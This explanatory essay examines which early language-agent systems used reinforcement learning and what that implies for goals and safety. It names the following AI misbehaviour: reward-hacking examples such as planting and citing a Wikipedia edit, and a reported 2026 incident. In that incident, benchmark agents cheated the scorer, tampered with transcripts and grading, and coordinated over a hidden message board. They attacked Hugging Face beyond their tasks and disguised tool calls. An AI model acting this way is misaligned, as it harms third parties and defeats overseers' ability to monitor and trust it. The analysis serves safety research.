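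Sometimes the model's name isn't in the developer's code. Chase's LangChain demonstration from November 2022 leaves the choice to the library. Text-davinci-003 came out on the 28th of that month, so the demonstration's date doesn't show which model it used. When a library supplies a default model, an update to the library can switch a program to an RL-trained model without any change to the program's own code. To tell whether a system from this period used an RL-trained model, a reader needs the exact model name and, if a library supplied it, the library's version.

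The two models also behave differently. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* compares them on labeling 250 Yelp reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labeled examples in the prompt, text-davinci-002 got 91.6% right and text-davinci-003 got 87.2%. With no examples, text-davinci-003 was more than 30 percentage points ahead. It also wrote summaries about 65% longer than text-davinci-002's. Scale AI supplied OpenAI with human feedback, so it had an interest in the new model looking good, though it did report that text-davinci-002 did better with four examples.

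If the pattern holds for agents, switching to text-davinci-003 would help LangChain's agent, which relies on instructions, more than ReAct, which relies on worked examples. This is weak evidence, because labeling reviews is very different from using tools.

*Benchmarking Generation and Evaluation Capabilities of Large Language Models* found a clearer advantage for the newer model in summarization. People rated summaries of 100 news articles, with each summary written to a specific request. On a scale from 1 to 5, text-davinci-002 averaged 2.3 for overall quality and text-davinci-003 averaged 3.2. The share of summaries with no factual errors was 64% for text-davinci-002 and 71% for text-davinci-003. The paper connects the gap to the difference between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. That is plausible, but OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two releases, so the gap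 doesn't measure the effect of PPO alone.

### The later model called davinci-002

In August 2023, OpenAI released davinci-002, a different model from text-davinci-002. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes it as a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models and notes that OpenAI did not train it to follow instructions. OpenAI also did not train it with FeedME, so an acting system built on it would have relied on far less human feedback than ReAct did with text-davinci-002.

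The two are easy to mix up because people often drop the "text-" prefix. Scale AI's comparison, written before the newer model existed, calls text-davinci-002 "davinci-002" throughout. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which uses the newer davinci-002 to generate text, calls the original GPT-3 "davinci-001", a name that differs only by the prefix from text-davinci-001, a FeedME model.

Someone who wants to reproduce ReAct's 78.4% could therefore pick davinci-002 by mistake and get a model that continues text but was not trained to follow instructions. If the agent then did badly, it would be wrong to blame ReAct's prompts. In sources from before August 2023, "davinci-002" could only be shorthand for an older model, most likely text-davinci-002. In later sources the name may refer to either model, and only the "text-" prefix or a description of the training can show which one is meant.

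## When reward reaches a model through its training data

OpenAI's FeedME and the training of SayCan's arm on filtered episodes both used ordinary imitation, on examples selected by a score. ReAct did something similar in a less well-known part of the paper, fine-tuning smaller models on transcripts that ended in a correct answer. Whether this counts as RL depends partly on the mathematics and partly on what "RL" should mean.

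### Where the two kinds of training agree

Write π(τ) for the probability that a model produces the transcript τ, and R(τ) for the reward that τ earns. RL tries to raise the average reward, which is the sum of π(τ) × R(τ) over all possible transcripts. Training moves the weights along the gradient of that sum. Because ∇π = π × ∇ln π, the gradient is itself an average over the model's own attempts:

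∇(average reward) = E[R × ∇ln π]

The gradient of expected reward with respect to the model's weights is called the policy gradient, and REINFORCE is the algorithm that follows it directly. In an acting system, the probability of a transcript also depends on what Wikipedia or an online shop returns, but those factors don't depend on the weights, so they drop out of ∇ln π.

Now let R be 1 for success and 0 for failure. The failures contribute nothing to the average. With ρ for the model's success rate,

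E[R × ∇ln π] = ρ × E[∇ln π, over successful attempts only]

Supervised fine-tuning on the successful attempts follows the average gradient over those attempts. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the RL gradient points the same way and differs only in length. If three attempts out of ten succeed, RL adds up their three gradients and divides by ten, while supervised training adds up the same three and divides by three. A different learning rate makes up for the difference.

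Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this argument to describe their method, which fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to a correct answer. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the general case. According to *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), GRPO also reduces to this form when the reward is binary and the comparison with the group average is removed.

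The agreement holds only at the weights that produced the transcripts. After one update the model is slightly different, and the old transcripts are no longer a fair sample of what it would do.

### Where they come apart

Suppose a model starts half of its searches well and half badly. Good starts lead to a correct answer 60% of the time and bad ones 20%, so the model succeeds 40% of the time. Among its successes, good starts outnumber bad ones three to one. A model that imitates those successes perfectly will start well 75% of the time and succeed 50% of the time. More training on the same transcripts can't improve it, because it already matches them. If the improved model produces new transcripts and again only the successes are kept for training, good starts rise to 90% and success to 56%. Another round gives about 96% and 59%. RL with fresh samples at every update would approach 60% without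 stopping at 50%.

Russo shows that, for one decision like this, the relative improvement from a single round equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean. Here that is (0.2 / 0.4)², or 25%, which raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. The gain almost disappears when the options barely differ. In Russo's example, two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Russo also proves that a model can't get worse by perfectly imitating its own successes.

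That guarantee compares the result with the model that wrote the transcripts. If the samples come from another model, training pulls the student toward that model's successes, including some the student would almost never have produced, and the gradient is no longer the student's policy gradient. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) covers both cases with one objective, in which each transcript counts in proportion to its reward and to how often the data source produces it.

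GRPO gives failed attempts a negative weight, while filtered training ignores them. When the samples come from the current model, this difference matters little, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average gradient unchanged. The probabilities of all transcripts add up to 1, so making successes more likely already makes failures less likely. The penalty mainly makes the gradient estimate less noisy. When the samples come from an older version or another model, the penalty can do harm, because training can push the probability of a failed transcript toward zero without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* gives this as the reason that dropping failures keeps training stable.

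In filtered training, the model learns nothing from a question it always gets wrong. Zelikman and colleagues found that their loop eventually stopped solving new problems for this reason. They addressed this by showing the model the correct answer, having it write reasoning that led there, and training on that reasoning with the hint removed. RL with a 0-or-1 reward has the same limitation, though, since a group of attempts that all fail gives it nothing to reinforce.

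### ReAct's fine-tuned models

Yao and colleagues wanted more training transcripts than people could reasonably write by hand. Citing STaR, they collected 3,000 ReAct transcripts with correct answers and fine-tuned PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion weights to reproduce them from the question or claim alone.

The paper doesn't make clear which model wrote the transcripts. Its appendix B.1 gives only the batch size and the number of training steps. Yao and colleagues explain in a Google blog post from November 2022 that the prompted PaLM with 540 billion weights wrote them, and that the successful ones were used to train the smaller models. So the samples came from a different model than the ones being trained, and the filter ran once. At 4,000 steps of 64 transcripts each, the smaller models saw every transcript about 85 times. Any resemblance to a policy gradient was weaker after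 the first step.

PaLM answered 27.4% of the test questions correctly. If it did about as well on the training questions, it needed about 11,000 attempts to produce 3,000 successes. The roughly 8,000 failures had no influence on the students.

On HotpotQA, the fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model beat all four prompting methods on the 62-billion-weight model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion-weight model beat all four on the largest PaLM. The second result means a student did better than the model that wrote its training data. Imitating only successes can produce this, as in the search example, but another explanation is possible. When Yao and colleagues read a sample of ReAct's failures, 29% were correct answers that didn't match the reference wording. Because the filter required an exact match, the students may therefore have learned how HotpotQA words its answers. The paper reports no run on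 unfiltered transcripts, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown.

The filter also let some bad reasoning through. In three of the 50 successful ReAct transcripts that the team read, the reasoning or the facts were wrong even though the answer was right. The sample is small, but at that rate about 180 of the 3,000 training examples would have had the same problem.

Fine-tuning on plain answers, or on reasoning without searches, worked much worse than fine-tuning on ReAct transcripts. Yao and colleagues think it taught the models to memorize facts, some of them possibly invented, while the ReAct transcripts taught them how to look facts up.

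Nobody ran RL on the students or on the PaLM model that taught them, so the task-level, history-level and system-level claims are true of the fine-tuned models. The selection-level claim is false because their training data was selected by checking against the correct answer.

### One method, two names

*ReST meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) turned this single round into a loop. Its agent searches the web in ReAct's format and writes a paragraph-length answer. The first agent is the large version of PaLM 2, a later Google model, working from a prompt. It works through 2,000 questions and generates several versions of each step, and an instruction-tuned PaLM 2 picks the best one. Fine-tuning on the chosen steps produces a new agent, which works through the same questions to generate data for the next round. The loop uses no human labels and never checks the final answers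 against a key.

The table shows accuracy on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that need two searches, as graded by another PaLM 2 call.

| Training | Smallest PaLM 2 | Largest PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | not able to do the task | 70.3% |
| After the first round | 54.4% | 74.0% |
| After the second round | 65.9% | 76.1% |

Fresh samples from a better agent seem to have mattered a lot. With the same amount of data, moving from first-round to second-round transcripts raised the smallest model's accuracy from 54.4% to 63.4%. Filtering by hand did not help. In a pilot, people removed about 30% of the examples as bad, and accuracy fell from 47.2% to 44.7%, a drop within the noise. Aksitov and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset made the format harder to learn.

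*ReST meets ReAct* (2023) describes its method as "growing-batch reinforcement learning with AI feedback". The method adapts an algorithm called ReST (reinforced self-training), which generates attempts, scores them, trains on the good ones and repeats. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) applies ReST to teams of cooperating models and calls it "an extension of supervised learning", though the two papers use nearly the same procedure.

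Mathematically, fine-tuning a model on its own correct outputs is better described as reinforcement learning (RL). *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) calls it "an implicit RL formulation" in which correctness is the reward. Zelikman and colleagues also trace their method to expert iteration, which they describe as an RL technique.

Those who prefer the second label can point to where the training data come from. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) distinguishes policy gradient methods, which sample from the current model as it interacts with its environment, from supervised fine-tuning, which uses a fixed dataset. The same paper shows that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of the policy gradient in which every demonstrated action has an advantage of 1. This holds no matter who wrote the demonstrations. If it were enough to make a method RL, WebGPT's behavior cloning would be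 RL too, and the term would no longer distinguish RL from supervised fine-tuning.

A better test seems to be whether the model being trained made the attempts itself, and whether training then scored the new attempts it made. By that test, Aksitov and colleagues used RL on their large model, though in a slow and coarse form. Their smaller models only imitated the large one, and ReAct's smaller models likewise imitated a larger one. FeedME is hard to place because OpenAI hasn't said which models wrote the top-rated responses. Best-of-n changes no weights, so it is clearly not RL on the model.

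Single-round filtering is still common. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), an agent's transcript enters the fine-tuning data only if its final program passes a strict test. It would be accurate to say that an agent trained this way had no RL, even though its training data was selected entirely by a reward of 0 or 1.

### "Verbal reinforcement" in Reflexion

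*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "reinforcement" for a method that changes no weights. On several tasks, the method builds on ReAct. When an attempt fails, a language model reads the transcript and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to do differently. The program adds the note to the prompt, and the agent tries the same task again. The prompt keeps at most three notes, so newer ones replace older ones.

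On ALFWorld, this agent solved 130 of the 134 games within 12 attempts at each. ReAct's 71% isn't directly comparable because it came from one attempt per game, but when ReAct alone was given repeated attempts, it stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. On HotpotQA, the program reported after every attempt whether the agent's answer exactly matched the reference, which a real user could not do.

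Shinn and colleagues state that they don't update weights, and they treat the notes as part of the policy. The task-level claim is therefore true of Reflexion, despite its subtitle, *Language Agents with Verbal Reinforcement Learning*. The selection-level claim is false, though, because the score determines which attempts the agent redoes.

The term "verbal reinforcement learning" no longer indicates whether a system's weights were changed. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, extends it to methods that use verbal feedback to train a model's policy.

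A frozen agent can also get its notes from a model trained with RL. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (Shalev, Ding and Jamnik, 2026) uses two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One acts and stays frozen. The other reads the frozen copy's transcripts and writes it a better system prompt. GRPO trains the prompt-writer on how well the frozen copy then does on the same tasks. The trained prompt-writer beat an untrained one on most held-out task types in both ALFWorld and MiniHack, a set of grid-based games. RL did not change the acting model, but it shaped the instructions that model follows.

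### Imitating a model that RL has trained

The teacher in ReAct's 2022 experiment had only been pretrained, but today's teachers have often been trained with a lot of RL. Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's outputs is called distillation, and the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained with RL, are a well-known example. *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as cheaper and more effective than running RL on the small model. A weak model may almost never reach a correct answer by itself, which leaves RL with little to reward, while a teacher's transcript always contains one.

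A student trained on a teacher's outputs can also pick up habits that RL gave the teacher. If RL had taught a teacher to write long replies because its reward model scored them highly, a student trained on those replies would write long ones too, even with no reward model in its own training. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) warns, without measuring the effect, that distillation passes on any biases or errors that RL gave the teacher. The method in that paper trains the student to go beyond the teacher in the direction RL had moved the teacher, so it could even amplify those biases and errors. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a related problem, "teacher hacking", in which a student overfits to the flaws of one teacher.

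Checking the training text for unwanted behavior may not keep that behavior out of the model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats an experiment that Alex Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature*. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves owls, and the teacher then continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes anything that refers to owls, and a student, which is a copy of the original model, is trained on what is left. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that the student in the original experiment also came to prefer owls, but not when it started from a different model than the teacher. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that the effect depends mainly on a shared starting point.

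These experiments show that a filter on visible content can miss what a student model picks up, though not that habits learned through RL spread in the same hidden way, since the owl preference came from a prompt. The risk is highest when a company fine-tunes a model on the outputs of an RL-trained version of that same model, which is a convenient way to train. ReAct's students were probably at little risk because they were separate models from their teacher and differed from it in size.

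Model-written text can also enter during pretraining. Some web pages collected after 2022 contain answers that people pasted from ChatGPT and other RL-trained chatbots, and a model pretrained on those pages learns to predict some of that writing. A base model from 2026 can therefore have learned what an RL-trained assistant sounds like without any fine-tuning. It is far less clear than with distillation how much of the assistant's behavior the model also learns, because the pasted answers are mixed with a great deal of human writing. This can hardly have mattered for PaLM and GPT-3, because very little such text existed when Google and OpenAI trained them.

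## What the absence of reinforcement learning shows about goals and safety

People who ask whether a 2022 system used RL usually want to know whether it could have goals of its own. There is a good argument that RL teaches a model to pursue outcomes, while a model that only learned to predict text has no outcome to pursue. It doesn't follow that a system built on such a text predictor remains a tool, though people commonly infer this.

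### Why prediction gives a model nothing to pursue

Earlier writers on AI safety sorted future systems into types such as agents, genies (which carry out commands) and oracles (which answer questions). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators*, they spent the 2010s arguing over which type was safest. In *Simulators* (2022), an essay from shortly before ChatGPT, a writer known as janus argues that GPT fits none of these types. Janus uses "GPT" to mean any model of this kind trained on next-token prediction, which would include PaLM.

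The argument depends on a detail of pretraining. For a document with tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, training minimizes

loss = −[ln P(x₁) + ln P(x₂ | x₁) + ln P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

Suppose the model gives the correct 40th token a probability of 0.2. The loss for that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, and training raises the probability. The model then predicts the 41st token from the real first 40, whatever it predicted for the 40th, so no update depends on the consequences of its predictions.

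RL, by contrast, trains an acting system on the consequences of its actions. When OpenAI ran PPO on its browsing model, a search query determined which pages the model saw, the pages determined what it could quote, and the score for the final answer changed how likely the model was to make that query.

Janus concludes that there is no reason to expect a pure predictor to form preferences about the consequences of its output. An agent that valued accurate prediction would be expected to make its text easier to predict, improve itself and avoid being shut down, but pretraining gives a model no incentive to do any of this. A predictor may still have to look ahead. Working out a player's plan helps it predict the next move in a recorded chess game, but training doesn't reward it if that player wins.

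Janus acknowledges two limits to the argument. It assumes that training produced a model that does what it was trained to do, and janus leaves open whether a predictor could end up with some other objective. Janus also asks whether a model would still differ from an RL agent if an agent trained to maximize reward had written all of its training text. Distillation from an RL-trained teacher comes close to this case. The same worry applies to text-davinci-002 if PPO models wrote any of the top-rated examples it was trained on.

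### A goal can come from the prompt

Janus also rejects the "tool" label. The essay defines a tool as a system optimized for one task, such as Google Maps, and nobody optimized GPT for a particular task. GPT resembled a tool because of how people used it. It waited for a request, kept no memory between requests and produced only text. Acting systems change all three. ReAct's program keeps a transcript, calls the model again without waiting for a person, and turns the text into searches or purchases in a simulated shop.

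*Simulators* distinguishes the model from the characters it produces, and janus compares this to the difference between the laws of physics and a person who obeys them. The model may have no goals even when a character it is playing has them. One prompt in the essay casts the model as a smuggler moving radioactive material across several borders, and the model works out the contacts, the bribes and the visa. Janus claims more generally that a good predictor can simulate agents with any objective.

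For safety, the character's behavior may matter more than what the model is "really" like. Janus cites the writer Veedrac's point that a model's actions can be as dangerous as an agent's even if the model doesn't care about their consequences.

ReAct is good evidence that goal-directed behavior doesn't need RL. Some of its household games take an expert more than 50 steps. With two worked examples and no reward, PaLM broke the goal into subgoals, kept track of them and looked for objects in likely places. ReAct on PaLM was an agent, if "agent" means a system that pursues an outcome through a sequence of actions. ReAct is weaker evidence that PaLM wanted anything, since PaLM would pursue the opposite goal just as readily if the next prompt contained it.

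Yao and colleagues evidently did not think a frozen model was safe by default. In their ethics statement, they warn that a language model connected to the web or to physical environments could look up private information or take harmful actions. They guarded against this by limiting the system to Wikipedia, which it couldn't edit, and WebShop, where the purchases weren't real. These precautions don't depend on how the model was trained.

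Imitation can also supply goals. WebGPT's demonstrators were trying to answer questions well, and a model that copies their commands behaves as if it were trying to do the same. In janus's view, imitation doesn't necessarily limit a model to the skill of the people or programs it learned from, because a predictor can learn from patterns across all its examples and so could do better than the best one.

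### The argument that goals in plain English are safer

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023) accept that systems built on language models are agents and argue that they are a safer kind. They define a *language agent* as a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents run on OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election. He spends the day campaigning, and by evening the whole town is discussing his chances.

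Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's case rests on how hard it is to turn an intention into a reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face. It learned to flip the red brick over instead. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled in a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished the race. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think a language agent would avoid both mistakes because its instruction would be a sentence the model can already interpret, such as "try to win the race".

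They make a similar argument about goals that generalize badly. Researchers trained an agent to open chests in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to one with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. RL had rewarded it for picking up keys as well as for opening chests, and the agent had no way to tell that the keys were only a means. With a language agent, a person can explain that the keys are only for opening chests.

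Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also put numbers on the benefit. They start from a 2021 estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied four probabilities to get the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI with catastrophic results, given that someone builds it:

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%

If language agents cut the first and third factors tenfold and the second by half, the probability of catastrophe falls to about 0.05%, a 200-fold reduction. If they cut the first and third by half and the second by a quarter, it falls to about 1.9%, roughly a fivefold reduction. The paper summarizes the benefit as roughly a factor of ten, but the inputs are its own judgments, and the range mostly shows how much the result depends on them.

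Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument requires only that nobody used reward to teach the agent this particular goal, so the underlying model can still have been trained with RL. They rely on gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both of which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and they report that RLHF can make models sycophantic. Writing the goal in English therefore doesn't remove the problem of specifying rewards, since RL may already have shaped how the model interprets English and what it does when a task goes badly. They also mention an InstructGPT model that explained how to steal without getting caught, apparently because it had learned to be helpful whether or not the request was harmful.

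They do consider the possibility that a future model has goals of its own and uses the agent to pursue them. They think this is unlikely for several reasons:

- Nobody tells the model that its outputs control an agent.
- Its weights don't change while the agent runs.
- It could carry out a long plan only by writing to the agent's memory, where people could read it.

These were reasonable descriptions of Smallville. They are much less true of agents whose prompts describe their tools and task, and a system with network access can leave notes outside its official memory.

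A commenter on the forum version asked how the agents would cope if the world changed so much that the underlying model lacked the concepts to reason about it, and why there was so little discussion of attacks on the model. Both questions concern the language model, which the argument largely takes as given. Whether the agents have real beliefs matters less, since Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say in the published version that it is enough for their arguments if the agents behave as though they do.

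They also foresaw that their strategy could fail commercially if language agents performed worse than RL agents, because developers would then have a reason to invest in RL. By 2026, researchers were training agents in ReAct's format with RL, so these systems were both language agents and RL agents.

### How reward teaches a trick that nobody demonstrated

Nakano and colleagues warn that if their model could fill in web forms, it could edit a Wikipedia article and then quote the edit as a reliable-looking reference. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, they write, the behavior "would likely be reinforced by RL" if the model happened to try it.

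The trick would work because the reward model receives only the question, the answer and the quoted references, with no record of the browsing, so it could not distinguish a quotation the language model had planted from one it had found. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount a real case with the same structure, in which people rewarded a simulated robot for grasping a ball. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the video.

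Behavior cloning doesn't encourage such a trick. Training on a demonstration makes the demonstrator's command more likely and everything else less likely, including edits that no demonstrator made. If demonstrators did plant references, a cloned model would do so about as often as they did, whereas with RL the rate depends on how well the trick scores.

The KL penalty that OpenAI used to keep the RL model close to the cloned one makes it possible to calculate how far this can go. If P₀ is the cloned model's probability of an output y and β is the strength of the penalty, the model that best satisfies the training objective has

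P(y) proportional to P₀(y) × e^(score(y) / β)

As an invented example, suppose the cloned model plants a reference once in 10,000 attempts, the resulting answer scores one point higher than an ordinary answer, and β is 0.1. This modest advantage multiplies the odds of planting a reference by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so the ideal RL model would do it in about 69% of its attempts. With a stronger penalty of β = 1, the odds would grow only 2.7-fold.

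A short RL run wouldn't get that far, and RL can't reinforce a trick until the model tries it. If the model tries a trick once in 10,000 attempts on average, there is about a 10% chance that it comes up in 1,000 attempts. In a million attempts, it would almost certainly come up, about 100 times on average. A model trained with RL on many graded tasks therefore has many more chances to find a flaw in the grading.

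Nakano and colleagues judged the risk from WebGPT to be very low because its browser only let it run searches and follow existing links. They note that a capable enough system might find a way around such limits, but theirs was far from that capable. They recommend requiring stronger evidence that web access is safe as models become more capable, both during training and after release. They also suggest tripwire tests to catch early any model that exploits its access.

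### The weaker version in best-of-n

WebGPT's evaluated models had no RL, but best-of-n selected their answers with a reward model that would have had the same blind spot. If the cloned model planted a reference once in 10,000 attempts and the reward model always ranked that answer first, the chance that a user would receive it from best-of-64 is

1 − 0.9999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.64%

Best-of-64 can make any behavior at most 64 times as common, so one that appears in one in 10,000 samples would appear in at most about 64 in 10,000 chosen answers. RL has no such limit, and the increase from best-of-64 also doesn't accumulate, since the rate before selection is one in 10,000 again on the next question.

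The effect would accumulate if a developer fine-tuned the model on the selected answers and repeated the process. Assuming perfect imitation each time, three rounds would raise the rate from 0.01% to 0.64%, then to about 34%, and then to almost 100%. This looped kind of filtered training behaves like RL.

Best-of-n has its own problem when actions have lasting effects, because it selects an answer only after the system has acted. The program discards 63 of the 64 answers, but it can't undo the browsing that led to them. If the model could edit Wikipedia, an edit made in a discarded attempt would stay on the page, and another attempt could quote it as an independent source.

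There is some evidence that pressure to please raters affected WebGPT. Nakano and colleagues write that their procedure gives models an incentive to pick references that raters will find convincing, even if these don't fairly represent the evidence. They see early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions built into a question, but a model trained only on demonstrations could have picked up the same habit. One remedy they suggest is debate, in which models are trained to find evidence both for and against a claim.

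### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a known software flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. Some of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from the research nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found over six days at OpenAI.

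OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, running on several models, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some had impossible tasks because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. While looking for ways to cheat, these agents noticed traces of other agents in a shared package repository, and one of them turned the repository's cache into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

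Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But from reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents then worked on replacing the target software, altering the transcripts or interfering with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack's main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

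The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the reverse-engineered flag would have passed.

This looks a lot like what Nakano and colleagues feared in 2021. The agents treated the score as their goal and pursued it through harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Their transcripts show that they joined the attack even though they recognized it was outside the scope of their tasks. That counts against the hope that an agent will stay within plain English instructions because it understands them.

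The agents reasoned in readable text, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had hoped, and without it the investigators could hardly have established a motive. But the agents had moved their shared plans to a place nobody was supposed to be using for messages, and about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated contained tool calls that the agent had successfully disguised, all on a small scale. There was also far too much text for three people to read. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyze it. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught any.

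RL may have caused the attack. OpenAI's recent models have had a great deal of RL, and a model trained on many graded tasks could be expected to focus too much on the scorer. The details of the attack fit a general habit better than a trick learned on this benchmark, because agents rewarded by this scorer would probably have learned that the flag alone was enough.

However, the investigation can't establish the cause, because it didn't cover earlier incidents during training or include a comparison with the same model without RL. Other factors could have contributed. Many agents had impossible tasks, one of the models was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and most agents arrived at a board already full of plans for cheating. A language model tends to continue in the direction of its context, so even one with no RL might join in the cheating after reading hundreds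 of messages from others taking part.

Some of the behavior is hard to explain as a simple pursuit of reward. Agents ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group, and Mother Jones quotes one agent's reasoning as "We should obey collective". If training had rewarded each agent only for its own score, it shouldn't have encouraged this. The behavior may partly be explained by some of these agents having already seen their flag and thinking the scorer would disqualify them, which left them little to lose. The agents may also have been following the board's written norms, which is closer to playing a role than to maximizing a reward.

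Inferring RL from behavior is also risky, as the correction about text-davinci-002 showed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions METR wants such investigations to answer, including whether misbehavior can be traced to specific RL runs that reinforced it. Answering that would require access to the training records. A controlled test would give the same impossible tasks and tools to pretrained, supervised and RL-trained versions of one model. The versions would also have to be about equally skilled, since otherwise the pretrained version might behave well only because it was too weak to find the message board.

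### What each claim would support

If the task-level claim is true, the model never learned a trick from the acting system's own scorer. This rules out the planted reference that Nakano and colleagues describe, at least as something learned from the task. It doesn't rule out behavior learned from earlier rewards. For example, an agent built on text-davinci-003 with a ReAct prompt satisfies the claim but could still bring habits from PPO to its new task.

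The history-level claim supports a stronger conclusion. If no RL ever changed the model's weights, most of janus's argument applies, and there is little reason to expect the model itself to care where its outputs lead. But the argument also depends on part of the selection-level claim, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts lets the consequences of its outputs influence its weights, even though the method counts as supervised learning. PaLM meets both conditions. The argument is weaker for text-davinci-002, because OpenAI chose some of its training examples based on people's ratings.

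If no component of a system learned from reward, nobody has to look for flaws in a reward function that a component might have exploited. But the absence of reinforcement learning is a poor guide to overall risk. SayCan has a component that learned from reward, a value function that estimates whether the robot can pick something up. If that estimate is wrong, the robot will probably grasp at nothing or skip a useful step. WebGPT has no such component, but its reward model still favors answers that look well supported.

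If no rating selected a model's training data or outputs, as the selection-level claim states, nothing pushed the model toward answers that merely please people. But training a model to predict text encourages it to repeat common misconceptions. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT, whose answers a reward model had selected, answered that you might cut yourself. WebGPT was also more truthful on the whole test set of such questions, so a system for which the selection-level claim is false can be more honest than one for which it is true.

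None of these claims supports a conclusion about misuse. The philosopher Yum has argued that making AI systems do what their users want also helps users who want to cause harm. Kirk-Giannini replied that the argument for language agents concerns only catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI system. The same limit applies to arguments from the absence of RL, because a frozen model that has no goals and follows its prompt faithfully will also follow a harmful prompt. What it can do depends on the actions its program allows.
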